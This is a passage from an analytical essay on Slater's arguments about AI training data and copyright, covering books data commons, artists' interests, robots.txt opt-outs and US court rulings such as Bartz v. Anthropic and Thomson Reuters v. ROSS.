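Slater used the paper in a submission to the US Justice Department, which had held a workshop with Stanford University on competition in AI. In his *Comment in re: DoJ and Stanford Workshop*, he argued that restrictions on training data would protect large technology companies, which already had plenty, and large media companies, which could sell licenses. He complained that the workshop's session on creators had ignored artists who use AI tools. He also argued that an individual artist's work would be worth very little to a model trained on billions of items. This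 is a reasonable case against expecting licensing to support most artists, but it does not show that they should get nothing, and the submission left out the paper's idea of a fund for writers.

### What followed in Europe and at Harvard

The paper had a documented successor in Europe, Open Future's *Outline for a European Books Data Commons* (2025), which Paul Keller wrote alone. The outline says that the idea arose in reaction to a December 2024 report on Google's agreements with European libraries, and that the plan also builds on the earlier work with Proteus and Creative Commons. Slater therefore helped with one of its sources, but nothing in the outline suggests that he worked on the European plan.

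Keller chose the safer approach and limited the collection to books free of copyright. Google had already scanned many of these for European libraries, but each library received only the scans of its own books, so Google alone had organized access to them all. The libraries would pool their scans and govern the collection together. Noncommercial users would get free access, while companies might have to register, state their purpose and pay. Because the scans already existed, Keller estimated running costs of only €500,000 to €750,000 a year, including at least four staff. The outline was only a proposal, and he had not found permanent funding.

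Harvard had already built something similar. In December 2024 its law school's Library Innovation Lab (2024) announced the Institutional Data Initiative, which grew out of the lab's own work and followed its project to publish court decisions. In June 2025 the initiative released nearly a million public domain books that Google had scanned from Harvard's shelves. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston et al., 2025) describes the collection but does not mention the 2024 paper in its text, acknowledgments or references. One person, Jennifer Vinopal of HathiTrust, connects the two projects. She took part in the workshops, and the Harvard team thanked her for guidance. Ideas could therefore have passed between the projects, but her involvement is not evidence that Harvard got its plan from Slater and his coauthors.

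The Harvard collection contains 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The team checked each volume against HathiTrust's copyright records and left out books that were known to be in copyright or whose status was uncertain. The 2024 paper was too pessimistic in describing Google as unlikely to share its scans, at least for books that are out of copyright. Google helped Harvard retrieve the scans and cleared the way for their release.

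It was right that such a collection would be old. About 60 percent of the full set of Harvard scans dates from 1820 to 1920. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a small modern language model could predict the text, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. Books from the 17th century scored about 2.5 bits per byte, those from the mid-19th century 1.4 and those from the mid-20th century 1.0. Scanning errors probably explain part of the difference, but much of the collection is unlike modern prose. The collection is more linguistically diverse than most web datasets, since about half the volumes are not in English.

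Harvard's first release was less help to start-ups than Slater and Masiello might have wanted, because it came with a noncommercial license and users had to give their contact details. The team called this a preliminary arrangement that would let it get to know early users. In *A new paradigm for publishing library collections*, Leppert, Cargnelutti and Brobston gave another reason for libraries to publish such data themselves: some AI companies were scraping library websites so heavily that ordinary readers were getting worse service. The project could help smaller developers, but it depended partly on money from the companies they would compete with. Microsoft and OpenAI gave unrestricted gifts, and Meta and the trading firm Jane Street later contributed too.

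Developers had used the books to train three models by August 2026, according to Lowry-Duda and colleagues. The developers of K2-V2, an open model, used them as long documents in a later stage of training, as the 2024 paper's argument about length would suggest. For the other two models, the books' age was an advantage. TypewriterLM learned only from English written before 1913, with Harvard's books supplying almost 98 percent of its training text, and talkie-1930 learned from English written before 1931. Both are small by current standards. Their developers trained them from scratch, as Slater and Masiello had hoped more groups would be able to do, but to study the past rather than compete with ChatGPT.

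## Copyright and access to data for training AI

The two designs for a books data commons differed over whether developers may train on copyrighted works without permission. Slater thinks US law generally allows them to. He came to the question through an earlier argument about what news publishers could demand from platforms that linked to their articles.

Slater made that argument in a response to *The Paradox of Open*, an essay from the think tank Open Future. His response is undated, but he called the European Media Freedom Act, introduced in September 2022, a proposal and Canada's Online Streaming Act, passed in April 2023, a bill, so he was writing between those months. Open Future had declared the "copyright wars" almost over and wanted supporters of an open internet to worry more about large platforms. Slater agreed about the platforms, but he thought large media companies were still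 seeking legal privileges, increasingly outside copyright law. For instance, Canada's draft news law would have let publishers bargain for payment even where copyright exceptions allowed free use.

As part of his alternative to such laws, he proposed public digital services that communities run for themselves, such as Wikipedia. He argued that commercial platforms could not meet all of society's needs, just as a bookstore cannot do a library's job. He did not mention AI then, but he soon approached it with the same suspicion of large rights holders.

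### Artists who use AI tools

In *Generative AI and Copyright Policy From the Creator-User's Perspective* (April 2023), Slater objected to treating the dispute as one between artists and technology companies, because many artists used the tools themselves. One of them, Kris Kashtanova, taught other people to make images with AI and faced harassment for it. Slater compared image generators with camcorders. Manufacturers first sold camcorders for filming family events, and Bill Murray and other comedians later used them to make their first short films. New tools can create opportunities for artists, but Slater chose examples that had turned out well, and a camcorder, unlike an image generator, could not produce a finished picture from a typed sentence.

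Slater's legal argument started from the rule that copyright protects a work's particular expression, but not its facts, ideas or style. A model that processes many pictures of dogs extracts information about what dogs look like, and then helps someone draw a new picture. Training does require copying the pictures, but Slater pointed out that a computer also makes a copy whenever someone reads a web page. He accepted that a system trained on one singer's work to write songs like hers would be a harder case. He focused on whether a developer had designed the tool to substitute for particular works.

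This describes most of what models do, but they also memorize some of their training material. Music publishers have sued Anthropic, alleging that its model reproduces full song lyrics. Slater acknowledged memorization in his later writing and treated it as an exception.

He also argued, as he later did to the Justice Department, that compulsory licenses would favor large media and technology companies, and he added that artists would see little of the fees. Some later support comes from Lisa Nandy, Britain's culture secretary, who told a House of Lords committee that licensing deals were working "very well for the bigger players" but not necessarily for smaller ones, as Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google IP boss*. Still, these problems are as much a reason to design a better licensing system as to have none.

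### Support for artists outside copyright

An illustrator can lose a commission to an AI-generated picture that copies nothing the illustrator drew. Slater called this a real concern in April. In September, Slater and Masiello (2023) wrote in *Beyond Copyright* that they doubted copyright was the right tool to address it, and they proposed several others.

Slater and Masiello first considered artists' complaint that AI developers had used their work without asking. Adobe had trained its image generator on licensed pictures, but some contributors still objected because they had not foreseen this use when they agreed to the license. Slater and Masiello favored shared norms and simple ways for artists to state their preferences. Spawning.ai was already collecting artists' objections, and the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion had taken them into account in training.

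On jobs, they looked to the Hollywood writers' strike. Writers earned more for a first draft than for revising someone else's, so a studio could save money by having AI produce the draft and paying a writer the lower rate to fix it. The union wanted writers to share the gains from the technology, and the agreement that ended the strike later that month gave them protection against this tactic. Slater and Masiello also suggested:

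- changing tax rules that favor buying equipment over hiring people
- retraining displaced workers, with incentives for companies to lead the effort
- a stronger social safety net, with a plan to pay for it
- labels on AI-generated work, so that people who want human-made art can find it, much as they can buy handmade goods

They answered the fear that cheap AI art would impoverish culture by saying that film and music were already full of sequels and formulaic hits. They wanted policies to increase media competition and support small, independent and nonprofit producers.

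These ideas address lost income more directly than copyright does, but Slater and Masiello gave no costs and said little about who would carry them out. Most would need new laws or funding, while artists can already sue for copyright infringement. A union contract also does not help a freelance illustrator, their example when explaining the problem.

### The freedom to learn

Slater gave the fullest version of his argument in his interview for the newsletter of a16z, the venture capital firm he had once advised. The interview probably took place in mid-June 2026, since he mentioned a hearing in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the week before, which Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity's Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) dates to June 11. The interviewer, Matt Perault, recalled that he and Slater had first discussed what position a firm like a16z should take on copyright, and had gradually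 moved to the broader idea of a freedom to learn. This makes it more likely that Slater influenced the firm's position.

Slater used "the freedom to learn" to mean a right to read, analyze and build on information that a person has lawfully accessed, including with a machine. Someone who buys a book can quote it, summarize it, reuse its facts and resell it, and the publisher cannot forbid any of this. Slater conceded that machines have no rights but said that the people using them do. The comparison with a book buyer works well for a reader with an AI assistant. It fits less well for a company that copies millions of books to build a commercial product, since no individual reader has ever been able to do that.

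Slater thought that copying lawfully accessed works to train a model was fair use, but that a model's output could infringe if it reproduced a protected work or character, such as Iron Man. He thought courts would usually hold the user responsible for such an output, and the developer only in some circumstances. Courts might consider whether the developer knew about the copying, profited from it, or had tried to prevent it by filtering outputs and removing duplicates from the training data.

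Slater's main precedent was Google Books. Google had scanned whole books to build a search index but showed readers only short snippets of those in copyright, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that this was fair use. Slater argued that a system can contain complete copies of books and remain lawful if it limits what it shows users. Google also removed books when rights holders asked, although the law did not require it. The precedent is limited because a language model, unlike a search index that helps people find a book, can write something they might read instead.

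Slater called public data "startup capital." He said OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to compete with Google, and that a licensing requirement would hurt future newcomers most because Google already has YouTube and its scanned books. Yet Google opposes such a requirement. Roxanne Carter, a public policy manager at Google, told the Lords committee that the company should not have to license material freely available on the open web, according to Tobitt. Slater could still be right, because a rule that costs Google money may cost its rivals more relative to their resources. But Google, his former employer, evidently does not expect to benefit from the requirement, and a16z invests in companies that would save money if they did not need licenses.

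He accepted two firm limits. A developer may not break through a paywall to get data, and nobody may sell copies of someone else's novel and excuse it by saying an AI produced them.

### robots.txt and lost traffic

Slater wanted website owners to have some control too, and his model was robots.txt, a voluntary text file in which owners state which parts of a site automated programs called crawlers may visit. In the 1990s, site owners complained that crawlers were overloading their servers. Some also objected to links that bypassed their front pages. Ticketmaster sued a competitor over such links and lost in 2003, as Perault recounts. With robots.txt, search engines did not have to negotiate with every site, and owners could still ask them to stay away. Google had a reason to comply because ignoring these requests would have pushed more sites behind logins. Robots.txt settled only part of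 the dispute. Courts settled another part by ruling that search engines' copying was fair use.

The arrangement also worked because search engines sent readers to the sites they copied, but an AI summary can make the visit unnecessary. PhoneArena's *Google finally lets websites opt out of AI Search* cites a study in which Ahrefs, a marketing software company, estimated that clicks on the top search result fall by 58 percent when Google places an AI Overview above the results. Slater granted that publishers had reason to worry and said Wikipedia did too, since it still has to pay for servers and needs visitors who may become contributors. He thought the remedies were access deals, paywalls and better opt-outs.

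Opt-outs have been slow to arrive. Publishers could already refuse to let Google train its Gemini chatbot on their sites, but to stay out of AI Overviews they had to block Google's search crawler, which also removed them from ordinary search results. Slater pointed to a new Google control as a sign that developers would respect publishers' wishes. Google began testing it in June 2026, once Britain's competition regulator had imposed a binding requirement, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. The control is therefore poor evidence for relying on voluntary cooperation, and Slater himself said that regulation now played a larger part in Google's decisions. Publishers who use it also give up their place in a product with more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI*.

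The AI Preferences group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for robots.txt, is writing a standard vocabulary that sites could use to permit or refuse particular AI uses of their content. Members have disagreed about how to categorize those uses. In October 2025 the discussion moved from categories based on what goes into an AI system toward categories based on what comes out, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025).

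In June 2026, Slater thought the IETF group could agree on training and search, with harder questions to follow, such as whether a site may stop a reader's own browser from summarizing a page. The group had already failed once to agree on a text. In March its chairs had proposed a pared-back version, and they were aiming for a proposed standard by August. But the August draft, Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), included a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus. Paul Keller also wrote the books paper with Slater. Even a finished standard would depend on developers choosing to follow it, because the group is not building any means of enforcement.

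### A subscriber and her AI assistant

Fair use is a defense only against copyright infringement claims. If a website can win under contract or anti-hacking law, it may not matter that copyright allows the use. Slater thought much of the debate was moving to these other laws. They could matter, for example, when a newspaper subscriber asks the AI assistant in her browser to summarize an article behind the paywall.

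She has paid for access, so nobody has bypassed the paywall. The assistant has to copy the article to process it, but this isn't training unless the company behind the assistant keeps the text and later trains a model on it. A short summary of the facts in new words would normally be lawful, but one that reproduced long passages or paraphrased the article almost sentence by sentence might infringe copyright.

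The newspaper could still object that its terms of service forbid AI tools. Perault relies on *X v. Bright Data*, in which a court refused to let the social network X use its terms to control the collection of public data it did not own, reasoning that federal copyright law overrode such a contract. But the subscriber's article is not public, and she probably accepted the terms when she signed up. Perault acknowledges that websites can often enforce terms people have expressly agreed to, so the contract may be the subscriber's biggest problem.

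The newspaper might also accuse the AI company of hacking. Facebook once won such a case against Power Ventures, a service that let users combine their social media feeds. In March 2026 a judge relied on that precedent to bar the AI company Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers through the assistant, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The full court refused to rehear the case, which has gone back to the trial judge, as Everything-PR's *Amazon v. Perplexity Heads to the Ninth Circuit Thursday* (2026) reports. The ruling favors the subscriber, but it binds courts only in the western states and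 concerned a temporary order.

Finally, the newspaper could block the assistant with software, and getting around the block might break the DMCA's rule on digital locks. Some news publishers now argue that robots.txt counts as such a lock. If courts agreed, robots.txt would change from a voluntary request to a legally binding one. Slater would rather loosen the rule, so that people could, for example, have any e-book they buy read aloud.

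In this example, the newspaper has at least received a subscription fee. The newspaper earns nothing when a search engine shows the same summary to people who never visit its site, so the subscriber's case is much easier for Slater than AI Overviews.

### The rulings on training

Slater predicted in June 2026 that US copyright law would have "a very clear answer" on training. Two district court rulings from June 2025 gave that prediction some support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm.

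The judges disagreed about harm to the market for human work. Chhabria thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing books, even if it copied none of their sentences, and that this would often make training without permission illegal. Alsup compared that complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. If, as Slater argued in 2023, the only harm that counts is a substitute for a particular work, most training is probably safe. If general competition counts too, a developer could lose even when everything its model writes is original. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both rulings depended on the evidence in their own cases, and the US Copyright Office had said in May 2025 that some training might be fair use and some might not.

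Slater read *Bartz* narrowly. He thought the problem with the pirated books was that Anthropic had kept them and perhaps secured them badly, and he saw no easy distinction between a pirated book in a download file and an ordinary web page. But Alsup also doubted that downloading pirated copies of books a company could have bought would ever be fair use, even if the company deleted them right after training. Chhabria was more lenient and considered the downloads together with their purpose. Slater's own principle, though, covers only *lawful* access, and it is hard to see how downloading from a known pirate site qualifies. His argument would be stronger for ordinary web crawling, where a developer often cannot tell which of billions of pages contain unlicensed copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use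 Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026).

Slater suffered a bigger setback on September 29, when the Third Circuit issued the first US appeals court ruling on AI training. ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of the questions in them from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service places above court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use was not fair, because ROSS used them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

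ROSS's search engine answered users with passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright, not headnotes. Under Slater's distinction between inputs and outputs, ROSS should have had a strong case, but it lost over the headnotes it used as input. The case does illustrate his concern for start-ups. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that ROSS had shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Thomson Reuters, meanwhile, was free to train its own AI search on the same headnotes.

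The ruling may not apply to chatbots. The court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, and a general-purpose chatbot does not compete with most of the pages in its training data as directly as ROSS competed with Westlaw. Rights holders still see the ruling as a warning to developers, and Madigan (2026) takes this view in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use.

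The next major test is a group of lawsuits against OpenAI in New York, where the two sides were still arguing in October 2026 over whether the judge should decide fair use without a trial. Google Books is a binding precedent there, but the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, told the court that AI training is different. It also cited the growing number of licensing deals, including OpenAI's with the Associated Press, as proof that developers who train without paying deprive owners of income. Slater, by contrast, had cited such deals to argue that the market for AI licensing exists only because fair use let developers build their models.
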